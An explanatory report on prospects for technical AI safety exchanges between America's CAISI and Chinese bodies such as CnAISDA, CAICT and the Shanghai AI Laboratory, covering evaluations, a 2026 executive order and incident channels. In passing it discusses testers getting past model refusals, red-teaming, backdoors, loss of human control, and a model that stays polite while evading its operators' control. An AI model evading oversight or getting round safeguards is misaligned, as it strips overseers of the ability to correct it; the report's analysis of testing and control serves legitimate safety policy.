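# Technical channels between American and Chinese AI safety institutions

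## What would a technical channel between the two countries' AI safety bodies be?

A technical channel between American and Chinese AI safety bodies would be a standing link through which specialists on the two sides exchange methods, findings or warnings about advanced AI. The specialists could work for the governments or for institutions the governments designate. A standing link has known contacts on each side and lasts beyond any single meeting.

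The obvious bodies to connect are AI safety institutes. *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, a November 2024 overview by Elmgren and Guest, describes these as government-backed technical institutions that focus on the safety of advanced AI. The United States and Britain set up the first ones in late 2023, and the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada followed. Some do research and others mostly recommend guidelines. The EU's AI Office regulates companies and does almost no research, but it represents the EU when the institutes meet. Several institutes put much of their effort into evaluations, and they write and release software that others can use to run evaluations.

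An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The tester sets the tasks, the conditions (which tools the model has, how many tries it gets, and whether its safeguards are on) and a rule for scoring. To find out whether a model makes biological weapons easier to build, a tester might ask it questions about laboratory work and have biologists mark the answers, or give one group of novices the model and another only a search engine and compare how far each gets. The conditions heavily affect the score. A tester who knows how to get round a model's refusals will also find abilities that a less practised one misses, so two honest institutes can publish different results for the same model.

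The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the standards agency of the US Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It launched in February 2025, at the time of the Paris AI summit. Some months later, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own and mainly represented China in international discussions.

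The agenda would cover cyberattacks carried out with AI, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they can no longer stop or correct it. The strongest public evidence that both governments share a concern is about human control. On 19 November 2026, China's president, Xi Jinping, told President Donald Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Nine days earlier, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had used much the same language about keeping human judgment in command.

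The evidence on the other dangers comes more from experts than from heads of government. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman drew on seven years of unofficial talks to discuss shared concerns about cyber and biological risks. The experts in Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) also identified cybersecurity as an area where the two countries are similarly vulnerable. AI Frontiers found little Chinese engagement with weapons risks before the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published its own risk evaluations in the summer of 2025.

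### Hotlines, dialogues and arms control

A hotline connects leaders or military commanders to keep a crisis from turning into a war. The people who answer it make decisions about armed forces and don't need to know how anyone tested a model. Press coverage has blurred the difference. The headline of ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls the line for AI incidents that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up "nuclear-hotline-style". The official Chinese list of results from that month's state visit, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), does not support the comparison. It puts the AI incident channel in the same item as the new AI dialogue, and a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries in a separate paragraph.

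The incident channel will be a technical channel with a narrow purpose if testers on one side can use it to send warnings that testers on the other side can check. If it connects two ministers' offices instead, it will be closer to a hotline.

A diplomatic dialogue is a series of meetings at which officials state positions and settle what to do next. The AI talks of September 2026 were a dialogue of this kind. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* names Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent as the two leads and places the talks inside the regular trade consultations. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese Commerce Ministry promised to follow up through the same trade mechanism. The dialogue might lead to a technical channel, though agreement between ministers that testing is important is not itself an exchange of tests. In remarks carried by ChinaTechNews.com's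 *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

Arms control differs from a technical channel because it aims to limit what each side does. Each side gives up something it could otherwise build or use, and each wants a way to check that the other has done so. A technical channel leaves both sides free to build what they like. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes the dialogue that Bessent outlined as coming "without a commitment to slow AI development". Trump, after agreeing to the incident channel, said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Opposing limits on American AI is therefore not in itself a reason to oppose a comparison of test methods. Such comparisons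 could still matter to arms control, since any future treaty on dangerous AI abilities would need tests that both sides accept.

### Track 1, Track 1.5 and Track 2

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between government officials, like the talks that He and Bessent led.

Track 1.5 dialogues bring together officials and outside experts. One Track 1.5 series has run since 2023, and MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports on its third meeting, in Beijing in August 2026. Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks took part, and the American participants included the Asia Society, a non-profit organisation. The meeting covered several subjects, including AI, trade and political trust.

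Track 2 dialogues involve only experts outside government, though many of them have held office. The best-documented example on AI is a dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). More than 30 people attended the round in Dubai in November 2025, including the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl. They worked on a scheme for sorting AI risks into tiers and tested risk-management measures on specific scenarios, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). More than 40 members attended the next round, in Munich in February 2026, where they also discussed the misuse of AI by non-state actors (CISS, 2026). Because participants don't speak for their governments, they can try out ideas more easily but can't make commitments.

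A link between CAISI and CnAISDA would fit none of these labels neatly. CAISI's staff are government employees, so on the American side it would be Track 1. CnAISDA's leading figures are mostly professors and heads of research institutions. AI Frontiers called the network's relationship with the Chinese government ambiguous, even though an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful state planning agency, had publicly confirmed government backing. An American official could therefore meet a scientist whose authority to make agreements is unclear.

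### How deep a link could go

A technical channel could involve any of six activities, listed here from the least trust required to the most: reading each other's published work, exchanging terms and methods, testing in parallel, testing jointly, sharing unpublished findings, and warning each other of incidents. A hypothetical case shows what the two sides would share at each level. Suppose a tester at CAISI discovers that an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, gives a novice real help with a step in making a biological weapon.

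If the channel consists only of published work, CAISI posts a report on its website and someone at the Shanghai AI Laboratory reads it. That reader sees only what the public sees. CAISI will have left out the questions and answers that would teach the dangerous step, so the reader learns that CAISI considers the model dangerous but has no way to check. Still, publishing requires no agreement or meeting, and it already works between China and the West. According to AI Frontiers, the Shanghai laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, in its own risk evaluations.

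Exchanging terms and methods takes a conversation in which CAISI's specialists and their Chinese counterparts explain whom they count as a novice, what they count as real help, and at what score they would raise an alarm. They need not discuss the model in question. When one side later publishes a finding, the other then knows what its words mean. This is slower work than it may sound. The experts in the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue spent part of both the Dubai and the Munich rounds on the meaning of "loss of control". Elmgren and Guest thought in 2024 that official testers could have such conversations even before China had named a national body. Their example was how to measure whether a model enables non-experts to make bioweapons. They wrote that the Shanghai laboratory or the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a quasi-governmental research institute, could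 give fairly authoritative information on that.

In parallel testing, the two sides agree on a test, each runs it on its own premises, and they compare results. If the model is open-weight, both can download it, so they only need to exchange a description of the test and, afterwards, their scores. For example, CAISI might get usable answers to 40 out of 100 questions while the Chinese testers get 15. The Chinese testers may have asked in Chinese and the model may refuse more often in that language, or the Americans may have had a better way of getting around refusals. Either explanation would help both sides judge how far to trust their own tests. Parallel testing is harder with a model that a company keeps on its own servers, because each side would need the company's permission, and an American company might not give it to a Chinese institution, or a Chinese company to an American one.

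In joint testing, specialists from both countries work on the same test, either in the same room or on a shared system. The Chinese testers see how CAISI's staff get past the model's refusals, and they read its full answers rather than only a score. The two teams can discuss immediately whether a given answer would really help a novice. Both teams also learn skills that work on other models, which can be beneficial or harmful depending on how they use them.

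Sharing unpublished findings goes further because one side reveals something that only it knows. For example, CAISI might tell its counterpart that a particular model gives dangerous help when prompted in a particular way. If the developer is a Chinese company, the Chinese institution may be able to do what CAISI cannot and press the company to take the model down and fix the next version, though copies that people have already downloaded will stay in circulation. The same message could also serve as instructions for misuse, so CAISI would have to trust both its counterpart's intentions and its ability to keep a secret.

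A warning of an incident is sent after something has gone wrong. CAISI might learn, for example, that somebody is using the model to prepare an attack and that it has hours to act. It would send a short message identifying the model, describing what it does and what has happened, and explaining what CAISI would like the other side to do. The warning may well contain less technical detail than a day of joint testing, but it still belongs at the end of the order for two reasons. It can be an embarrassing admission, especially when the model is the sender's own, and the receiver has to decide quickly whether to believe it. If the model in this case came from a Chinese company, an unexpected American warning could look like an attempt to drive a competitor off the market. Chinese testers who had compared results with CAISI for a year would have some basis for judging. That is one reason to take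 seriously the advice in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking" before the crisis comes.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for incidents. Neither has announced a standing link between CAISI and CnAISDA.

Much about the agreed arrangements is still open. The dialogue, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, was due to hold its next exchange in November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither the staffing of the incident channel nor the steps after an alert were public. Two days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's appeal for coordination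 on AI risks, but it does not mention either safety body or indicate whether the November exchange took place.

The only kind of exchange visibly open between the institutions themselves, then, is reading each other's published work. Their governments, however, have promised to warn each other of incidents, the kind of exchange that demands the most trust. That promise could still involve the institutions, since somebody has to judge whether an alert is real, and testers are better placed to do that than trade negotiators. The next occasion for the two presidents to say more is the G20 summit in December, where NCUSCR expects them to meet again (*Summarizing Shenzhen*, 2026).

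## What is the American centre allowed to do?

CAISI may test AI models, publish the results, help write voluntary standards and sign voluntary agreements with companies. It can't make a company hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. Its published mission neither permits nor forbids an arrangement with a Chinese institution, so more senior officials would probably decide. In June 2026, a presidential order gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, the deciding role in classified tests of AI's hacking ability, and gave CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only an advisory role.

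### From safety institute to standards centre

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 to define the risks of AI systems and offer guidance on reducing them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). In August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It planned to work closely with the British institute in suggesting safety improvements to both companies, according to an article on longform.social.

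On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become CAISI, and complained that national security had been used for too long to justify "censorship and regulations". The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives the centre six tasks. Three would have suited the old institute: drafting guidelines and voluntary standards, testing models under voluntary agreements, and developing test methods with other agencies.

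The other three concern foreign countries. CAISI is to measure the abilities of American and adversary AI systems and report on the state of international competition. It is to search adversaries' systems for foreign influence and backdoors, which are hidden features that let an outsider get in or change what a system does. It is to represent American interests abroad by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and by securing American dominance of international AI standards.

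The statement doesn't name the adversaries, but the centre has published assessments of models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai, according to NIST's news list. A Chinese institution would therefore be dealing with a body whose job includes looking for hidden flaws in Chinese models and setting international standards before China does. Still, international work is part of the centre's mission, and an official could defend comparing test methods as a way to shape those standards.

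The mission also affects what CAISI's staff could most easily discuss with Chinese colleagues. They are to focus on "demonstrable risks", and the examples given are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list omits loss of human control, the concern that Xi and Bessent both voiced in November 2026. The wording leaves room for other risks, but staff would find less support in it for discussing loss of control than for discussing bioweapons.

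Observers disagreed at the time about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. MacKenzie was largely right about the testing, which has since grown to cover more companies. Carvao's reading fits the international role better, because the 2025 statement presents foreign governments mainly as regulators to resist or adversaries to watch.

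The centre has since changed its name again. In late September 2026 Trump promised to rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence", as IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reports, and the federal government adopted the term. The centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, now has the new name as its heading. It replaces "AI" with "SI" throughout and leaves the six tasks almost word for word as they were. The centre's 2026 agreements with companies and most of its published work use the name CAISI.

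### Voluntary agreements and a small budget

Neither the 2025 statement nor the current page mentions a law that establishes the centre. Lutnick could change its name and mission by announcement, and a later Secretary could presumably do the same. Congress could prevent that by writing the centre's mission into law.

CAISI is part of NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department. The department also contains the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls. According to the 2025 statement, CAISI will regularly coordinate with BIS. Chinese scientists who met CAISI's testers would be talking to people who work closely with the officials who decide which American chips and software Chinese organisations may buy.

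CAISI gets access to unreleased models by asking developers for it. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which joined OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, CAISI may examine a model before and after its release. The developer may supply a version with some or all of its safeguards removed, so that testers can see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the public has never seen, according to NIST figures in Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

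CAISI can't stop the release of a model, even if it finds that the model helps a novice to grow a dangerous virus. It can tell the developer, recommend changes and alert other agencies. It may have slightly more influence over sales to the government. It has agreed to support evaluations for the General Services Administration, which runs much of federal purchasing, so companies that want federal customers have a reason to care about its results.

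The centre is also small for the work it does. It had about $10 million for its operations in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a commercial blog post. NIST as a whole had $1.85 billion. If one specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million pays for 40 and leaves nothing for computing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing on the coming AI talks with China, notes that the agreements have strengthened the case for much more money, because CAISI now has to judge systems that cost billions of dollars to train. Without more money, exchanges with China would take time away from testing new American models.

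### Three leaders in four months

In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Asia Society attributes his removal to his past work as a researcher at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name). The Commerce Department then chose Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science.

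Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Fall resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Raman, previously dean of engineering at Purdue University, had only just taken over NIST. A Chinese institution that had begun talking to CAISI in early April would have been dealing with its third American counterpart by the end of July.

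Burns's removal may affect a channel more than the turnover does. The people best able to work with Chinese specialists to compare tests of advanced models often learned the work at one of a few companies. If a past job at Anthropic can end an appointment in four days, officials with such a background have good reason to avoid politically risky activities like regular contact with China.

CAISI's freedom to publish also came into doubt. According to Asia Society, administration officials reportedly told it in June to pause its evaluation reports while they implemented the new presidential order. The pause either ended or had exceptions, because NIST lists assessments of two Z.ai models, one released on 16 June and the other on 14 August. More recently, the centre has published advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on how to measure "uplift", the extra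 ability a person gains from using AI. The draft is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. Both subjects would belong on the agenda of a channel with China, and Chinese institutions can already read both documents.

### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It required the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the strongest models, both within 60 days.

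In outline, a developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber abilities pass a certain threshold. The NSA's director decides. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The developer and the government then choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early. Earlier drafts of the order set 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

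Asia Society describes the classified tests as a joint effort with CAISI, but the order never names the centre. The agencies in charge must consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, when they design the process. When the NSA's director decides whether a particular model is covered, the order's list of people to consult includes the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA, but nobody from NIST. CAISI's staff may well help in practice, since they have tested more of these models than most other officials, but the order doesn't guarantee them a role.

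Officials finished the framework in early August and chose not to publish it. Forlini (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the public doesn't know which models it covers, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed unknowns including whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

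The secrecy limits what CAISI could tell a Chinese counterpart. The score for cyber abilities at which the Americans would raise an alarm is now classified, so CAISI's staff couldn't reveal it even if they knew it. The order doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons, and CAISI's own evaluations of those dangers are unclassified by definition, so its testers are freer to discuss biology than hacking.

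#### Is the system really voluntary?

The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing of AI models. Just Security argued that the president could not create such a system without authority from an existing law or a new one passed by Congress, and that courts would otherwise block it immediately.

Even so, the administration held back two models that same month. It barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, in what the Brennan Center (2026) called a "chaotic" ban. The ban was based on export control rules, which were a strained fit according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. OpenAI then confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

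Think tanks on both the right and the left concluded that the government was now licensing models in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued this in June, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* did so in August. They have a point about companies' freedom to refuse voluntary tests, since a developer that has watched the government cut off a rival's foreign users will think hard before declining one.

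None of this gave CAISI new powers. BIS administers export controls, and the administration put the pressure on OpenAI. CAISI might gain indirectly, because nervous companies are more likely to cooperate with it. But if its testers told Chinese colleagues that an American model had failed a safety test, they couldn't promise that the model would stay off the market.

### Who else in Washington tests AI?

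Asia Society calls the American problem an "expertise-authority gap". CAISI has more people who know how to test frontier models than any other part of the government, but little power to act on what they find. The agencies with more power mostly exist for other purposes.

The NSA comes closest to having both. It breaks into foreign networks, protects American ones and knows a great deal about AI, and its director also commands the military's cyber forces. This background equips it to judge whether a model is dangerously good at hacking, but makes it a poor choice for explaining its own methods to Chinese scientists. Asia Society doubts that the agency belongs in the first stages of the talks.

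The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons, has less political weight but more experience of secret testing. Since April 2024, it and the national laboratories have tested in a Top Secret setting whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The NNSA and Anthropic also built classifiers, programs that recognise dangerous nuclear questions so that a model can refuse them. The two organisations are sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

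Asia Society thinks weapons of this kind may be the easiest subject for an early technical exchange with China, since neither government wants other countries or terrorists to acquire them. But secrecy is a serious obstacle, because a good test of whether a model gives correct answers about bomb design has to include those answers. It would be safer for the two sides to compare how well their classifiers catch dangerous questions than to compare the questions and answers themselves.

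The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that coordinates cyber policy, helped draft the June order and has tried to become the lead agency on frontier models. Asia Society considers it a poor fit because it focuses on network defence, while AI also poses other dangers. The office may also soon change leaders. Hindustan Times' *Kirsten Davies set to replace Sean Cairncross as national cyber director* (2026) relayed reports in November that Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would take over the post.

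CISA's problems are more basic. It has lost more than 1,000 people, a third of its workforce, and has had no Senate-confirmed head since Trump returned to office (Matishak and Smalley, 2026, *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain*). It would be a natural place to send a warning that someone was using AI to attack hospitals or power stations, so its losses matter for any incident channel as well as for testing.

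On 4 October Trump added another body, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It will consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent.

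How the Force will work with CAISI is unclear. Bessent, who leads the AI talks with Beijing, now sits on the Force with the head of American intelligence, which could help a channel with China. If the two agreed that CAISI should meet Chinese testers, few officials could object. But the Force could also give the intelligence agencies, which tend to keep such work secret, more say in decisions about AI testing.

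### Could CAISI sign an arrangement with a Chinese body?

CAISI's mission lets it make voluntary agreements with "private sector" developers and evaluators. It doesn't mention agreements with foreign governments or their institutes. CAISI would have difficulty using the private-sector clause for an agreement with CnAISDA, which the Chinese state backs.

CAISI's work with the British institute shows that the silence is not a ban. According to the EA Crux Project wiki's page *US AI Safety Institute*, the two bodies had an agreement to cooperate and jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, before its release. The cooperation continued after CAISI's mission changed in June 2025, and NIST lists another joint exercise with the British in 2026. So CAISI can still do technical work with a foreign government when its superiors approve of the partner.

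China would be a much harder case than Britain, which is an ally and isn't subject to CAISI's instructions to investigate adversaries' systems. The joint test in 2024 also depended on Anthropic's willingness to give both governments access to its model before release, which a Chinese institution could hardly count on. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a presidential memo of June 2026 separately directs those agencies to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries.

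The centre's mission doesn't specify who would have to approve an arrangement, but its place in the government suggests who would expect a say. Raman, who is both NIST's director and CAISI's acting head, would have to want it. The Commerce Secretary would have to accept it, because that office sets the centre's mission. Bessent would need to agree that it fitted the official dialogue. The State Department would probably want to be consulted too, because it and the Commerce Department co-hosted the first meeting of the international group of AI safety institutes in 2024. If the arrangement touched on cyber abilities, the NSA could object that it put classified thresholds at risk.

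Because so many officials could block a proposal, its content would matter a great deal. A plan to compare published methods for measuring biological uplift would use unclassified material, cover only dangers named in the mission and require nothing from an American company. A plan to jointly test an unreleased American model would require the developer's consent, and the secret framework could restrict it. CAISI's staff could prepare the first proposal largely by themselves, but someone with more authority would have to approve sending it.

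## Who could be the counterpart on the Chinese side?

No single Chinese body does what CAISI does. CnAISDA is responsible for talking to foreign AI safety institutes but has no testers of its own. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) both test models, but neither speaks for China. TC260, a standards committee under China's internet regulator, publishes official frameworks of AI risks but doesn't test models. CAISI might therefore need one Chinese partner for comparing tests and another for agreeing on terms.

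### How China ended up with a network

In 2024 several groups wanted to become China's AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews, describes new institutions in Beijing and Shanghai and websites that claimed to represent a national institute. In July the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, which some observers took as a hint that a national testing body was coming. In September Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". No official announcement came for months afterward.

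Observers noticed CnAISDA's website just before the Paris AI summit. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) found that the site was only in English, had many broken links, and named ten experts but no director. On 11 February 2025 CnAISDA held an official side event at the summit. *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), reports that Xue Lan, who chaired the event, introduced CnAISDA as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, which would represent the Chinese side in dealings with other such institutes. Xue heads I-AIIG, which helped to organise the launch, so its reports on CnAISDA come from an insider.

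CnAISDA also presented a text with six proposals, including that the United Nations be the main place for consultation and that the AI safety institutes discuss common risks and share good practice. Singer and colleagues reprint the English and Chinese versions side by side. The English calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, while the Chinese calls only for early warning about such systems. The difference matters a lot to testers, because a threshold is a score that somebody has to agree on in advance.

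Singer and colleagues attribute the choice of a network to domestic politics. A network let the government give all the main claimants a role without choosing a winner, and each could carry on with its own work. The network also put no new safety requirements on Chinese AI companies. Canada and France had already built their institutes out of existing organisations. Britain instead gave its institute about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA lacks such resources for testing.

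### Members, leaders and the Chinese name

CnAISDA has eight members. Two are universities, Tsinghua and Peking. Four are research institutions: the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other two, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), belong to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In July 2026, I-AIIG listed the same eight members that DigiChina had found on the website in February 2025.

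Unlike the others, CCID has done little work on AI. It supports more than twenty industry bodies, including the semiconductor association, and Singer and colleagues suggest that its role may be to coordinate or to represent industrial development. Another part of CCID works with the military industry, which would give American officials a reason for caution even if that part had no role in the network's safety work.

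Tsinghua is the centre of the network. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are there, as are its best-known figures. Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has been CnAISDA's main public voice, though its website doesn't list her. She leads the Tsinghua centre that runs the long-standing talks with Brookings. The website does list Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Wei Kai of CAICT, according to AI Frontiers.

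According to I-AIIG's report of the launch, CnAISDA's members set it up with the support of the Chinese government, but the report doesn't name a ministry that supervises it.

The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety before development, and Singer and colleagues think the order may be tailored to each audience. The Chinese name also calls the body a research network, which describes it better than "association" does. The word for safety, *anquan* (安全), also means security. DigiChina points out that CAICT published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018, before the present field of AI safety had taken shape. If a Chinese partner proposed an *anquan* test, CAISI's staff would have to ask whether it looks for software flaws, forbidden political content or help with bioweapons.

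### The 2024 search for a counterpart

Before CnAISDA existed, foreign institutes had to work out for themselves whom to approach. Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, systematically reviewed public sources for government-linked institutions whose work resembled that of the American and British institutes. It sorted that work into technical research and evaluations, standards, and international cooperation. To avoid double counting, it listed research or cooperation meant specifically to promote standards only under standards. It identified five institutions as the most promising counterparts.

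| Institution | Research and evaluations | Standards | International cooperation | Recommended topic for contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Evaluations |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Research, evaluations and international cooperation |
| BAAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | International cooperation |
| TC260 | No | Yes | No | Standards |
| I-AIIG | No | No | Yes | International cooperation |

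Elmgren and Guest also considered Peng Cheng Lab, which supplies computing power for training advanced models, but judged it less suitable because of its close links to the Chinese military. A review of public sources can show that an institution has published a test, but not how well its staff test in practice or whether their superiors would let them discuss their work with Americans.

Much of the table is still accurate. CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and BAAI are now members of CnAISDA, and I-AIIG is a member through Tsinghua. TC260 is still not a member, and its importance for AI safety has grown the most since 2024.

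### The candidates compared

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the strongest public record of the kind of testing that CAISI does. It runs OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation platform, and created SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions that covers manipulation and help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In 2025 its researchers assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models. In his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark judged the findings similar to those of Western laboratories.

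The laboratory is also used to dealing with foreigners. Its safety lead, Chaochao Lu, appears with OpenAI's head of safety systems on the participant list of SCAI (2025), an AI conference in Singapore. The government backs the laboratory, but mainly to support the Chinese AI industry and produce technical breakthroughs. CAISI would be sharing findings with people whose employer is also meant to help Chinese AI succeed, although CAISI has much the same duty towards American AI.

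CAICT is closer to government and to companies. It has tested AI products since 2018, and ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, reported that CAICT had launched its 2026 safety evaluations. Its Fangsheng platform checks models for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". It also checks whether a model appeals for rights or expresses hostility to humans, which Elmgren and Guest read as a possible sign of concern about loss of control. This test measures a model's statements about itself, so it would miss a model that stays polite while evading its operators' control.

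CAICT also manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, through which 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments in December 2024. CAICT's president attended the alliance's February 2026 meeting with a senior ministry official, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*. CAICT would be a sensible place to start if CAISI wanted to alert a Chinese company to a fault in that company's model. It is a less certain partner for comparing tests, because Singer and colleagues found the quality of some Chinese members' evaluations hard to judge from outside.

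BAAI has its own evaluation platform, FlagEval, but its greater strength has been bringing people together. Foreign safety researchers have spoken at its annual conferences, and it has been closely involved in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists issue joint warnings. It has also worked with Singapore on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. BAAI is now the most awkward choice for Americans because the US government put it on the Entity List in March 2025.

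The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) functions as a safety institute for the city of Beijing, not for China as a whole, though its name could mislead a foreigner. It isn't a member of CnAISDA, but its director, Zeng Yi, is one of CnAISDA's listed experts. It appears to run safety evaluations of Chinese models. It is very open to foreigners. In March 2026 it helped run a programme in which more than 50 experts from around the world discussed a planned report on frontier AI risks, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), a Chinese body that hosted the meeting. An earlier World Internet Conference publication, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*, lists Zeng and a Cambridge researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, at the head of its contributors.

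Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, describes the conference in *AI Safety in China #24* as close to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and thinks the conference's reports could influence the regulator's views. Even so, Beijing-AISI's official standing is municipal, and the city opened another facility in March 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026).

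#### TC260 and the security agencies

TC260, formally the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, has more official weight than any of the institutes. The Cyberspace Administration guides its work on AI, and the committee can turn safety ideas into national standards. Its record on extreme risks is uneven. An early draft of its standard for generative AI mentioned deception and biological weapons as long-term risks, but the first draft of the more authoritative national version left them out, as Elmgren and Guest noted in 2024.

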